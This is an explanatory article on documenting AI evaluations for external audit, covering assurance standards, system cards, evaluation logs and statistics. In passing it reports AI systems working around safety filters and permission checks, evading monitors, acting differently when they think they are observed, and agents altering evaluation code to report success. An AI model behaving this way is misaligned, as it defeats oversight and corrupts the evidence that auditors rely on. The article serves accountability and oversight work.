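# Documenting AI model tests for external audit

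## What an external audit is and what counts as evidence in one

In an external audit of an AI developer, an independent outsider examines whether the developer's claims are true and whether its practices meet stated criteria. It is modeled on the financial audit, in which an outside accountant checks a company's books so that investors don't have to take the company's word. The practice is new in AI. Developers mostly test their own models and publish a summary at release, so an outsider who arrives later has to judge the tests largely from the developer's records. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires yearly audits of the largest AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objected that the law depends on a profession that does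 not exist. In September 2026, Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

### Models, configurations and tests

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts during training and which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. A checkpoint doesn't include the configuration, which is everything else in the system that affects its behaviour: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, rules that route a request to one model or another, and sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,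 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by several dozen researchers for how such audits should work, points out that switching on one new tool or loosening one filter can change how easily people can misuse a system, even when the checkpoint stays the same.

Developers test models in two main ways. The first is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the model's answers. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), for example, covers a broad range of academic subjects. The second is a red-team exercise, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. The team often looks for inputs that make the model misbehave. The result is a list of the failures the team found, and a short list may mean that the model is safe or that the team ran out of time.

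### Audit, evaluation and verification

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between evaluation, verification and auditing, terms that people in the field often use loosely. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified person methodically examines evidence of what an organisation does, builds, keeps on file and says about itself, so that others can be confident that its statements are true, that it meets applicable standards, or both. For frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, they add that the auditor must be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information.

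A laboratory that sets a model 500 hacking tasks and counts the successes is evaluating the model. Someone who checks that the published success rate matches the logs is verifying a claim. An auditor may do both, but also asks whether the developer followed its own safety policy and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. A researcher who probes a public chatbot from home does useful work, but this is not an audit in this sense.

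*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as an independent function inside the company that checks governance, risk management and internal controls and reports directly to the board. The developer's own staff usually do the work, although outsiders may do some or all of it. The more important difference from external audit is that internal auditors report to the people who run the company. Gomez and colleagues also observe that most outside scrutiny of frontier developers has covered particular capabilities and safeguards, or security certifications. They found little evidence of assurance over governance and controls across the whole company. By the definitions above, much of what developers have commissioned from outsiders so far is evaluation.

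Three more terms recur in any audit. A claim is a statement by the developer that someone can check, such as a test score or a statement that a safeguard was active on a given date. "We thought about safety before release" is barely a claim, and verifying it would provide little information. A representation is a formal statement by the developer to the auditor, usually signed by senior management, such as a letter confirming that the company has handed over all the relevant information. It comes without direct proof, so the auditor has to judge whether it is reasonable and consistent with the other evidence. Assurance is the degree of confidence in the auditor's conclusion that the evidence examined justifies.

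### From a claim to a conclusion

Accountants also have rules for auditing claims about subjects other than money. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the global standard for this work, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). Under it, the auditor needs criteria, or benchmarks for judging the subject, then gathers evidence, and then concludes whether the developer's statement contains a material error. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor who finds them unsuitable should not apply them just because the client wrote them.

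Take a simple claim: "this model scored below our danger threshold." Suppose that the developer's benchmark has 200 questions on hazardous laboratory work, that the threshold is 20% and that the model got 28 questions right, or 14%. The claim is that the score fell below the threshold. The criterion is the threshold together with the rules of the test. The evidence is whatever shows that the test took place and came out as stated. To accept the claim as a statement about danger, and not only about arithmetic, an auditor would have to know a good deal:

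- Which checkpoint the developer tested, and whether customers now use the same one. Developers hold many at once, including research versions and variants for particular clients.
- What configuration surrounded it. A model with its safeguards on may refuse dangerous questions, and the scorer may mark each refusal as a wrong answer. If this model refused 30 of the 200 and could have answered half of those correctly, its real ability would be 43 out of 200, or 21.5%, which is over the line. Testers of dangerous capability therefore want a version with minimal safeguards.
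- What the questions measure, and whether a person who could answer them would be any closer to causing harm.
- How the score came about: who or what graded the answers, how many attempts the model had at each question, and how much luck could have moved the result. With 200 questions, a score of 14% fits a true success rate of anywhere from about 10% to 19.5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With 50 questions and the same score the range would run from about 7% to 26%, and the claim would be much weaker.
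- Where the 20% came from, and whether the developer fixed it before seeing the score.
- How many other runs there were. A developer that ran the test five times and reported the lowest result would have told the truth about one run. The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements.
- Whether the model behaved as it would in ordinary use. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, as Krywko relates, although the effects were small on average.
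- What the developer has changed since the test.

An auditor who can settle only some of these points can still reach a conclusion, but it has to be limited to those points. For example, the auditor can legitimately find that the developer calculated its reported score correctly, but that finding doesn't establish whether 14% is safe.

When a threshold concerns how often a model does something harmful, the number of trials limits what even a perfect result can prove. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this limit the evidential ceiling, defined as the largest factor by which one result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 trials, a model that fails once in a hundred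 would give no harmful answers only about 5% of the time, so that result favours a model that never fails over this one by roughly 20 to 1. A model that fails once in ten thousand would give no harmful answers about 97% of the time. The result therefore barely distinguishes it from a model that never fails, even though it would give about a hundred harmful answers in a million such requests.

Kaur finds that the harm rate below which a benchmark stops being informative falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. For very rare harms, no benchmark of feasible size is enough. Above the threshold rate, a run with no failures is strong evidence, stronger even than a single reproducible failure. The same reasoning applies to red-teaming, whose value as evidence depends on how well the procedure distinguishes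 a safe model from an unsafe one. A high rate of successful attacks does not by itself show that the procedure can do this.

### Which evidence is stronger

Auditors give some kinds of evidence more weight than others. The table lists four kinds from weakest to strongest, using the 14% score as the example.

| Evidence | What it would be here | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | A letter in which a senior manager confirms the score | The manager may be mistaken or dishonest |
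| Document | A summary that staff wrote after the test | The writer may have left out awkward results |
| Original record | The log that the test software wrote during the run, with each question, answer and grade | Someone may have edited it, or withheld the logs of other runs |
| Reperformance | The auditor's own run of the same test on the same checkpoint | The test may be a poor measure of the danger |

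This ranking follows from general rules in the IAASB's standard and in *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, though no accounting body publishes it in exactly this form. Both boards rate evidence that the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. The PCAOB prefers original documents to copies and conversions. The IAASB prefers a written record made during a meeting to a later spoken account of it. The IAASB also treats representations as necessary but not sufficient, so an auditor who has a reliable one must still collect the other evidence.

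Recalculation, or checking the sums, falls between reading a log and rerunning a test. An auditor who has the log of the 200 questions can count the answers marked correct without running the model. This would catch a mistake in the spreadsheet, but to catch a grading program that marked good answers as wrong, the auditor would also need to read a sample of the answers.

The log still comes from the company under audit. When auditors use information from the company, the PCAOB tells them to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls that are supposed to ensure both. Completeness is harder to test for someone auditing AI tests, because the log of a run the company chose to hand over doesn't show whether other runs are missing. If an outside laboratory's report reaches the auditor through the company as an electronic file, the auditor should also find out where the file came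 from and whether the company altered it, or test the controls over how the company handled it.

The IAASB warns that generalisations about reliability have important exceptions, and some arise in AI testing. An auditor who reruns a test through the developer's own interface cannot see which checkpoint is running, so a well-protected original log may be better evidence. Reperformance also cannot show how a system worked in the past. If the claim is that a filter was active throughout March, a test in June shows only how the filter works in June, and the auditor still has to rely on the records. A larger quantity of evidence does not make up for poor quality, so ten summaries drawn from one faulty log are no better than the log. Agreement between different kinds of evidence is worth more, for instance between a log, a separate record of computer use and an interview with the engineer who ran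 the test.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors also give their conclusions at different levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion in positive form, saying that the developer's statement is correct in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, stresses in *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* that the risk never falls to zero, so no audit can give absolute assurance.

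Limited and reasonable assurance require different work from the auditor. Someone giving limited assurance on the 14% score might question the testing team, compare the result with those of earlier models and read a handful of answers. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would have to understand the controls over how the company produces its scores, and would need more than the staff's word that those controls exist. An auditor who finds something suspicious during a limited engagement has to keep investigating until the matter is resolved. The IAASB also requires a limited assurance report to warn readers that its assurance is substantially lower than that of reasonable assurance. The warning matters because "nothing came to our attention" can sound like a finding that nothing is wrong, even when the auditor examined little.

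An auditor who cannot get the evidence for either grade of assurance must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law allows. Claims about a period are harder to support than claims about a moment, and a conclusion about how a process worked last quarter does not extend to the next quarter. Brundage and colleagues incorporate the two grades into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, on which reasonable assurance corresponds to the second level.

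### The records, and why publishing them is not enough

Most of the written evidence comes from four kinds of record. A model card, or the longer system card that frontier developers publish at release, describes the model and states the developer's claims about it. An evaluation record describes what happened in one test, in enough detail for someone else to check or repeat it. A validation report gives the reasons for concluding from the results that the model is fit for a stated use or that a risk is acceptable. An audit trail records who did what to the model, its data, its tests and its release, and when.

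Brundage and colleagues think that developers cannot rely on transparency alone, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. Publishing how a model might help someone make a chemical weapon, or exactly how a safeguard works, could help the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Developers rarely publish the precise conditions of a test, or enough to show whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Readers also need expertise and someone to question. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. That is an overstatement, since an auditor can recount a score from a log without help, but the log will not usually include the developer's reason for setting the threshold at 20%.

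## Model cards and system cards

A model card is usually the first document about a model that an auditor reads. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. The paper addressed products such as face-recognition systems, which failed more often on darker-skinned women and whose errors came to light only after the people affected complained. It recommended that developers publish test results separately for each group, with enough context to show where the model should not be used.

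### The nine parts of the original card

The template has nine parts. Mitchell and colleagues filled it in for a small model that detects smiles in photographs, and their example shows what each part is for:

- Model details cover the developer's name, the date, version and type of the model, its licence and a contact address. With the version number, a reader can match a known fault to the right model.
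- Intended use covers the purposes and users the developer had in mind, and the uses it advises against. The smile detector was for amusements such as cartoon smiles and for helping blind people with pictures, and the card warned against using it to infer emotions.
- Factors are whatever might change how well the model works, such as the people in the picture, the camera or the light. The developer lists the factors that matter and the ones it tested, and explains any difference. The smile detector's card named race and skin type as relevant but had results only by age and gender, because the public dataset lacked the other labels.
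- Metrics are the measures of performance, with the reasons for choosing them, any decision threshold and the uncertainty.
- Evaluation data means the test sets, why the developer chose them and how it processed them. Some should be public, so that third parties can use them.
- Training data should get the same detail. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that trade secrets may prevent this, and in that case asked for basic figures on the groups in the data.
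- Quantitative analyses are the results, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors. When the detector reported a smile on an older man, it was wrong much more often than for other groups.
- Ethical considerations include sensitive data, possible harms and the steps taken against them. A developer who cannot work out how likely a harm is should write that it considered the question and doesn't know.
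- Caveats and recommendations take in whatever is left, such as groups missing from the test data.

Almost everything on this list is a claim in the auditor's sense or helps make one precise. The template doesn't require the model's actual outputs.

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to accompany datasheets for datasets, which describe the data that goes into a model. A FactSheet, proposed by researchers at IBM, covers a whole AI service, which may contain several models. It resembles a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets a standard.

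### How the system card grew from it

The 2018 template suits a model with a single task. The models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell will attempt almost any task described in words, so their developers cannot list every use or every relevant group in advance. Customers also reach these models through filters and refusal rules. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, point out that these partly determine who can get an answer, so a test of the model alone may miss unfairness in the product. The system cards of OpenAI and Anthropic cover the safeguards as well as the model. Google still uses the name "model card", as in its Gemini 3 Pro Model Card of 2025.

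Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a typical recent example, although Anthropic released version 5.2 in November. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, but Fable has filters that block hazardous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is open only to vetted customers. The card is more than 210 pages long and covers seven areas of testing.

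| Area | Pages, roughly | Examples of what Anthropic tested |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 31 | Help with chemical and biological weapons; ability to automate AI research |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; resistance of the safeguards to attack |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Replies to harmful and harmless requests; child safety; political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of agents; obedience to malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files |
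| Alignment | 49 | Misleading users; cheating in training; ability to evade monitoring |
| Model welfare | 27 | Interviews with the model about its circumstances |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, science and professional work |

The space given to each topic has changed considerably since 2018. Anthropic now describes its training data in a few paragraphs, as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material. The benchmark for bias between social groups, which was the main concern of the original proposal, takes up about three pages. Much of the new material comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to testing its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the results. Anthropic therefore also uses the card to report its progress on these commitments.

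Anthropic wrote the card and ran most of the tests in-house. Outside testers, including the independent evaluation group METR, supplied some results, and the contents page lists Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Cards normally come out on release day, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) did on September 3. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on June 26, when the company was opening the models to a small group of trusted partners and planned a general release in the following weeks.

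Length alone can make a system card hard to review. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, is 319 pages long. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reviewer who had read several similar cards that year admitted to skipping parts of this one.

### What surveys of cards have found

Most published models come from much smaller developers, whose cards are often incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), by Liang and colleagues, covered 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, of which the last two matter most to an auditor. In another survey, only 16.8% of 61,665 cards had an ethics section.

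The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers, not documents. Its 2024 edition used 100 indicators and drew on public material and reports that developers submitted. It can show an auditor which companies disclose a lot, but a company-wide score generally doesn't establish that a given document describes the model under audit. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) makes this criticism and addresses the problem.

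Xu and colleagues examined how much of the information missing from a card its developer had published elsewhere. They studied 26 open models that can write code, from 10 publishers, looking for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, including consent, licensing, pay and energy use. They used a language model to answer five yes-or-no questions about each aspect in each document, ranging from whether the document mentions the aspect to whether it contains something checkable, such as a figure or a link. The score, from 0 to 5, was the number of yeses before the first no.

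The cards alone averaged 1.77, and in 55% of cases the card had nothing on the aspect. The researchers then followed the cards' links to papers, dataset cards, code repositories and pages about the publisher, which made 77 documents in all. The average rose to 2.82, and the share of cases without evidence fell to 34%. Carbon emissions are the clearest example. None of the 26 cards used Hugging Face's field for them, although the technical papers for several of the models had the figures. Pay and working conditions remained obscure even after the search.

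Part of the rise comes from how Xu and colleagues scored the models. They gave each model the best score that any of its documents earned, so extra documents could raise the average but never lower it. After weighting, their automated grader agreed exactly with human annotators on about 76% of cases. The scores measure only disclosure, so a developer could get full marks on pay by publishing a very low wage. Every model in the sample is open, so the scores can't be generalized to the system cards of closed developers. The finding that a blank in a card doesn't mean the developer has never disclosed the fact probably does apply to them.

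Following links from model cards also introduces errors. The paper on StarCoder2, a family of coding models, gives emissions figures only for the two smaller versions, yet the largest version got full marks because its card links to the same paper. The Code Llama card lists emissions of 65.3 tonnes for training nine models, while the paper, which its publisher later updated, lists 228.55 tonnes for twelve. Such mismatches barely changed the averages, but a figure for a different model is of no use to an auditor examining a single model.

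### What an auditor can do with a card alone

An auditor who has only the card and its links can begin by listing the card's claims, with the checkpoint, configuration and threshold each depends on. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor is too broad to check. Its supporting figure is much more useful. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This claim is specific enough for an auditor to list the evidence needed to support it: the number of completions, the rule for flagging one, and an estimate of how many cases the monitor misses.

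Next, an auditor can compare results within the card. Anthropic commits to making clear which configuration each section tested, so the auditor can go through the seven areas and mark any result that doesn't identify its configuration. The summary should agree with the chapters, and the card should agree with the company's other publications, but reviewers have found a card and a risk report that described the same staff survey differently.

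Readers can scrutinise a card without access to internal records, partly by comparing it with earlier cards to see where the developer has changed its position. In September Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, and attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, compared the November card with its predecessors and found no meaningful change in the section on training. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the next threshold for biological risk, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what test result would have shown that it had. Mowshowitz also disputed the company's conclusion about automated AI research, citing METR's estimate a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

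Scores from different cards can be hard to compare. OpenAI warns that it changes its graders, datasets and policies over time, and that a new card's figure for an old model may come from a later version of that model. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have different scores in its own card and in Astra's, and both could be accurate. Comparing disclosure across cards is also difficult. When Xu and colleagues looked for large changes in disclosure between successive releases, they counted 14 declines and 7 improvements from the cards alone, but 7 declines and 16 improvements when they included linked documents. Changes in disclosure scores were also more closely related to how heavily the publisher had rewritten the card than to how many releases separated the models. An auditor who finds that a topic has disappeared from a card should therefore look for it elsewhere before concluding that the publisher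 stopped disclosing it.

The auditor can also list what is missing, and software can now do some of this. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool that compares an extended model card with five policies, including the EU AI Act, in under two minutes for about $3. Its ratings correlated fairly well with those of experts, at 0.63 for violations and 0.76 for relevance. The twelve practitioners who tried it took 28 minutes on average to fill in the card. The tool assesses only the description, so a developer that describes a safeguard it never switched on could still get a good rating.

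### What a card cannot show

Developers select and summarise the results that appear in a card. Readers have no log to check those results against, and they cannot tell from the text whether any runs were discarded. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that a standard format could prevent misleading results in the near term. They wanted cards to be used alongside other methods, including third-party audits.

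For example, on September 22, nineteen days after release, OpenAI revised the HealthBench scores in its card for GPT-6 Astra because the original runs of this medical benchmark had been misconfigured. Readers could not have discovered the mistake from the original card. OpenAI had the records and found it.

A card also can't establish that the model the developer tested is the one on sale. Anthropic states that its results come from the final snapshots of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 unless it specifies otherwise, but a reader can't compare the tested weights with the weights that customers use. The tested configuration can also differ from the product. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks without system-level safeguards, so even a correct score doesn't describe the full product.

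### Late results, edited cards and missing conditions

A card published after release may describe the tests accurately, but it doesn't show that the developer had the results when it decided to release the model. On September 22, after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card with scores on updated versions of its alignment tests. The change log gives the date of the addition, but an auditor would also want the dates of the test runs.

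Edits that a developer makes without notice are harder to deal with, because readers can't detect them from the current card alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published change logs. OpenAI's log records, among other changes, that it removed a comparison plot "to reduce confusion". But nobody can check that a log is complete without a copy of the earlier version.

The material a card links to can also change while the card stays the same. Xu and colleagues found that the cards for two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeQwen1.5, link to code repositories that now have different names and describe the later Qwen3 models. An auditor can guard against this by downloading the card and everything it links to on the first day, and storing a checksum of each file (a short string computed from the contents, which changes if the contents do). Xu and colleagues did this for all 77 documents they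 used.

Developers sometimes report test conditions incorrectly. Two days after publishing its June card, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on the Vending-Bench benchmark, from "max" to "high". Omitting conditions is a more serious problem. Vladimirova and colleagues find that recent reports and cards often contain measurements of bias without enough detail to compare them, citing the technical reports on GPT-5 and Mistral's Mixtral as examples.

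One experiment shows how much a result can depend on test conditions that a report leaves out. It tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women, and counted stereotyped words against a 5% limit. When the model continued a story, it exceeded the limit for all four groups. When it wrote a memo for a personnel department, it exceeded the limit for none. A developer that had used only one of these tasks could truthfully have reported either result, depending on the task. Reporting standards for single tests try to prevent this. Until a developer supplies the test conditions, an auditor can treat the score as little more than a claim that some test took place.

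### Whether cards are marketing

Critics can reasonably object that cards are largely advertising. In its Astra card, OpenAI introduces a product called dots as "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything", language that would also suit a sales page. Developers have a commercial motive to write this way, since Liang and colleagues found that model cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. The developer also chooses which benchmarks to include and which results to put in the summary.

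A common defense of model cards and system cards is that developers can be held to what they publish. Mitchell and colleagues expected that people harmed by a model might use its card to pursue remedies, and some laws now accept a card as a form of compliance. Developers also publish unfavorable findings. OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. These admissions make the cards more credible, although a developer could admit some faults and leave out worse ones.

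Specific claims in model cards and system cards can be checked, provided someone eventually sees the test records. For example, OpenAI reports that its defences against one type of hidden malicious instruction improved from 96.23% to 99.79%. If the logs showed different numbers, the company would have to explain the discrepancy. A description such as "remarkably capable" is too vague to check in this way.

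## Evaluation records

An evaluation record stores the details of one test run and should include the test conditions that model cards often omit. An auditor needs the model's answers and their grades to check a score, and the questions, the settings and access to the same model to repeat the test. A developer may keep enough for only one of these, for instance every answer but not the instructions that led to them.

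Much of the recent guidance concerns automated tests, in which software puts questions to the model and grades the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators, but a developer needs the same records. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) focus on agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps. They read hundreds of agent logs, compared the problems they found with reports from evaluation groups, and concluded that a pass or fail result alone doesn't support the inferences people draw from it.

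### The fields of a record

Even a correctly calculated score can mislead if any of these is missing from the record:

- The checkpoint, and the company that served it. Different companies may run the same model with a shorter context or with its weights stored at lower precision, and the International Network warns that the resulting capabilities can differ materially. A low score from a degraded copy would make the model look safer than it is.
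- The system prompt, and every other instruction the model received. In agent tests, instructions come from the benchmark, the surrounding software and the model's provider, and they can conflict. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, instructions about abstaining clashed with the agent's other prompts and lowered its accuracy.
- Sampling settings, together with reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally raises scores. Answers can vary even at the least random setting, partly because of how providers batch requests, so identical settings don't guarantee an identical rerun.
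- Tools and scaffold. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, prompts and a loop in which to act. Adding a missing tool has often raised scores by more than 10%, so a failure may reflect the scaffold more than the model.
- The token budget, which caps how much text the model can process during a task (a token is a word or part of one). Cybersecurity agents have kept improving as evaluators raised the budget by factors of ten and more. A low score may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.
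- The version of the test set. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, which makes the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct option. On that one o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, relate.
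- Attempts per task, and the rule for combining them. The developer might count a task as passed if any attempt succeeds, if most do, or only if all do.
- The grader and its version. The grader may be a rule, a set of software tests or another model. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- Exclusions, meaning any tasks or answers that the developer left out of the count, with the reasons. Vladimirova and colleagues observe that bias tests often drop refusals as missing data, which hides whether a model refuses some groups more than others.
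- Errors, such as crashes, timeouts and broken tools. Software that counts a crash as a failed task will understate what the model can do.
- Full transcripts of what the model received, wrote and did. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents found answers in online blogs, looked up the future state of the code they were supposed to fix, or altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. The score alone would not have revealed any of this.

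### From the plan to the log file

The evaluator should start the record before running the test. It should state the test's purpose, which ability the test measures, why the chosen questions measure that ability, how answers will be scored, and any threshold that applies.

Elicitation is the work of finding prompts and settings that bring out what the model can do. An evaluator who tunes the prompt on the questions used for the final score may overstate the model's ability. The International Network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of questions in each group matters more. The evaluator should also record the settings they tried and dropped.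 For a test of dangerous ability, too little elicitation is the more worrying error, because a determined user may get more out of the model than the tester did.

The evaluator gives the test code a version number and records its commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the code. Before the final run, the evaluator does small trial runs to catch bugs and confirm that the software is capturing logs. Each log should have a tag that marks it as a debugging, development or final run. An auditor can use these tags to tell a trial from a second try at a better score, provided that staff applied them honestly and before they saw the result.

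After the run, someone has to read at least some of the transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling them at random or choosing unusual ones, such as runs that hit a token limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. If a reader finds a fault, the evaluator should document it, decide whether to rerun the affected part, and record that decision.

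### The Inspect log

Test software can produce much of this record automatically. Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for every evaluation. Its documentation calls each question a sample. The table lists the main fields described in UK AISI's *Log Files* and how an auditor might use each.

| Field | Contents | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| `status` | Whether the run has started, succeeded or ended in an error | Finding incomplete runs |
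| `eval` | The test, the model and the time of creation | Matching the log to a published score |
| `plan` | The method of putting questions to the model, and the generation settings | Finding the prompting method and sampling settings |
| `samples` | Each question, the model's output, the target answer and the score | Recounting the score and reading what happened |
| `reductions` | Combined scores for questions asked more than once | Seeing how several attempts became one score |
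| `results` | Overall scores | Comparing them with the model card |
| `stats` | Tokens used | Checking the budget |
| `error` | The error message, if the run failed | Finding out why it stopped |
| `log_updates` | Later changes to the log's labels and metadata | Seeing who changed what |

Inspect writes a log even when a run crashes or someone stops it. A retry creates a new file with the same task identifier, reuses the results of finished questions and leaves the old file in place. An auditor who receives one log can therefore ask for any others with that identifier. A status of "success" means only that the run is complete. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference manual for the logging functions, describes a recovery option that treats questions still in progress at the time of a crash as terminated by the operator. Once every question has an outcome, the recovered log also gets the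 status "success".

Staff sometimes have good reason to change a log, for instance after finding a bug in the grader. Inspect's function for editing scores keeps the original score beside the new one, with the author's name and the reason. Staff can similarly mark samples as invalid, and Inspect also records who changed a setting during a run, and when. But staff don't have to use these functions. The documentation also explains how to load a log, change its contents and save it over the old file, and anyone with access to the folder can delete a file. An auditor would need tamper-evident storage, which is part of the audit trail, to detect overwritten or deleted logs.

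Inspect also records limited information about the model. It identifies the model by a name, such as `openai/gpt-6-luna`, which doesn't establish which weights or filters the provider was using under that name on the day of the test. By default, it keeps raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, although staff can turn on full logging. For several large providers, it also stores an identifier for each request, which an auditor could ask the provider to match against its own records.

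### A worked example: 24 passes in 200 tasks

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can complete 15% of one kind of hacking task. The log of the final run shows 24 passes in 200 tasks, or 12%, with one attempt at each. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200), or about 2.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 7.5% to 16.5%. The interval includes 15%, so the test hasn't ruled out that the model meets the threshold. At the same pass rate, the developer would need about 450 tasks to bring the top of the interval below 15%. Holding back some of the 200 tasks for tuning would widen the interval.

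The interval covers only sampling error. If 40 of the 176 failures were crashes and the developer excluded them, the score would be 24 out of 160, or 15%. If the grader had wrongly failed one in five correct answers, the true score would be 30 out of 200, also 15%. An auditor could find either problem in the log but not in the published score.

The number of attempts could matter much more. If every attempt at every task had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. But some real tasks are easy for the model and others are beyond it. At the other extreme, a model that always solves the same 24 tasks and never solves the rest would still score 12% after ten attempts. An intermediate case is a model with a 90% chance on 20 of the tasks, a 10% chance on 60 and no chance on the other 120. It would also average 12%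 on a single attempt, but would reach about 30% after ten.

Differences in difficulty can only lower the ten-attempt figure, so 72% is the maximum if attempts at the same task are independent, but they may not be. A model that misunderstands a task may well misunderstand it every time, which lowers the figure further, while an agent that learns from its failed attempts could succeed more often than the formula predicts. An auditor can't tell these cases apart from a log with one attempt per task. This matters for the threshold because an attacker can usually try more than once.

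Statistical models can help analyze the scores when the log contains repeated attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, proposes one such method in its report AI 800-3. The method estimates the difficulty of each question and separates the sources of variation in the scores. In NIST's tests on 22 models and three benchmarks, it generally measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

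### What the reporting schemes require

Developers rarely publish full logs, and several schemes specify what they should report instead. EvalCards and Evaluation Cards have nearly identical names, but different teams created them for different purposes.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a form for briefly summarizing a model's test results. It lists the languages and input types tested, and gives the benchmark, metric and prompting method for each score, along with safety results and any third-party risk assessment. When they tried to fill in the form for three models from public sources, they found large gaps. They couldn't determine the metric or prompting method behind the benchmark scores for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0. They found no safety results for Qwen3-4B-Base, and OLMo 2's safety score was a single average over six datasets. The form has no separate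 field for the token budget or the number of attempts, so even a complete EvalCard might not resolve the uncertainty about 24 passes in 200.

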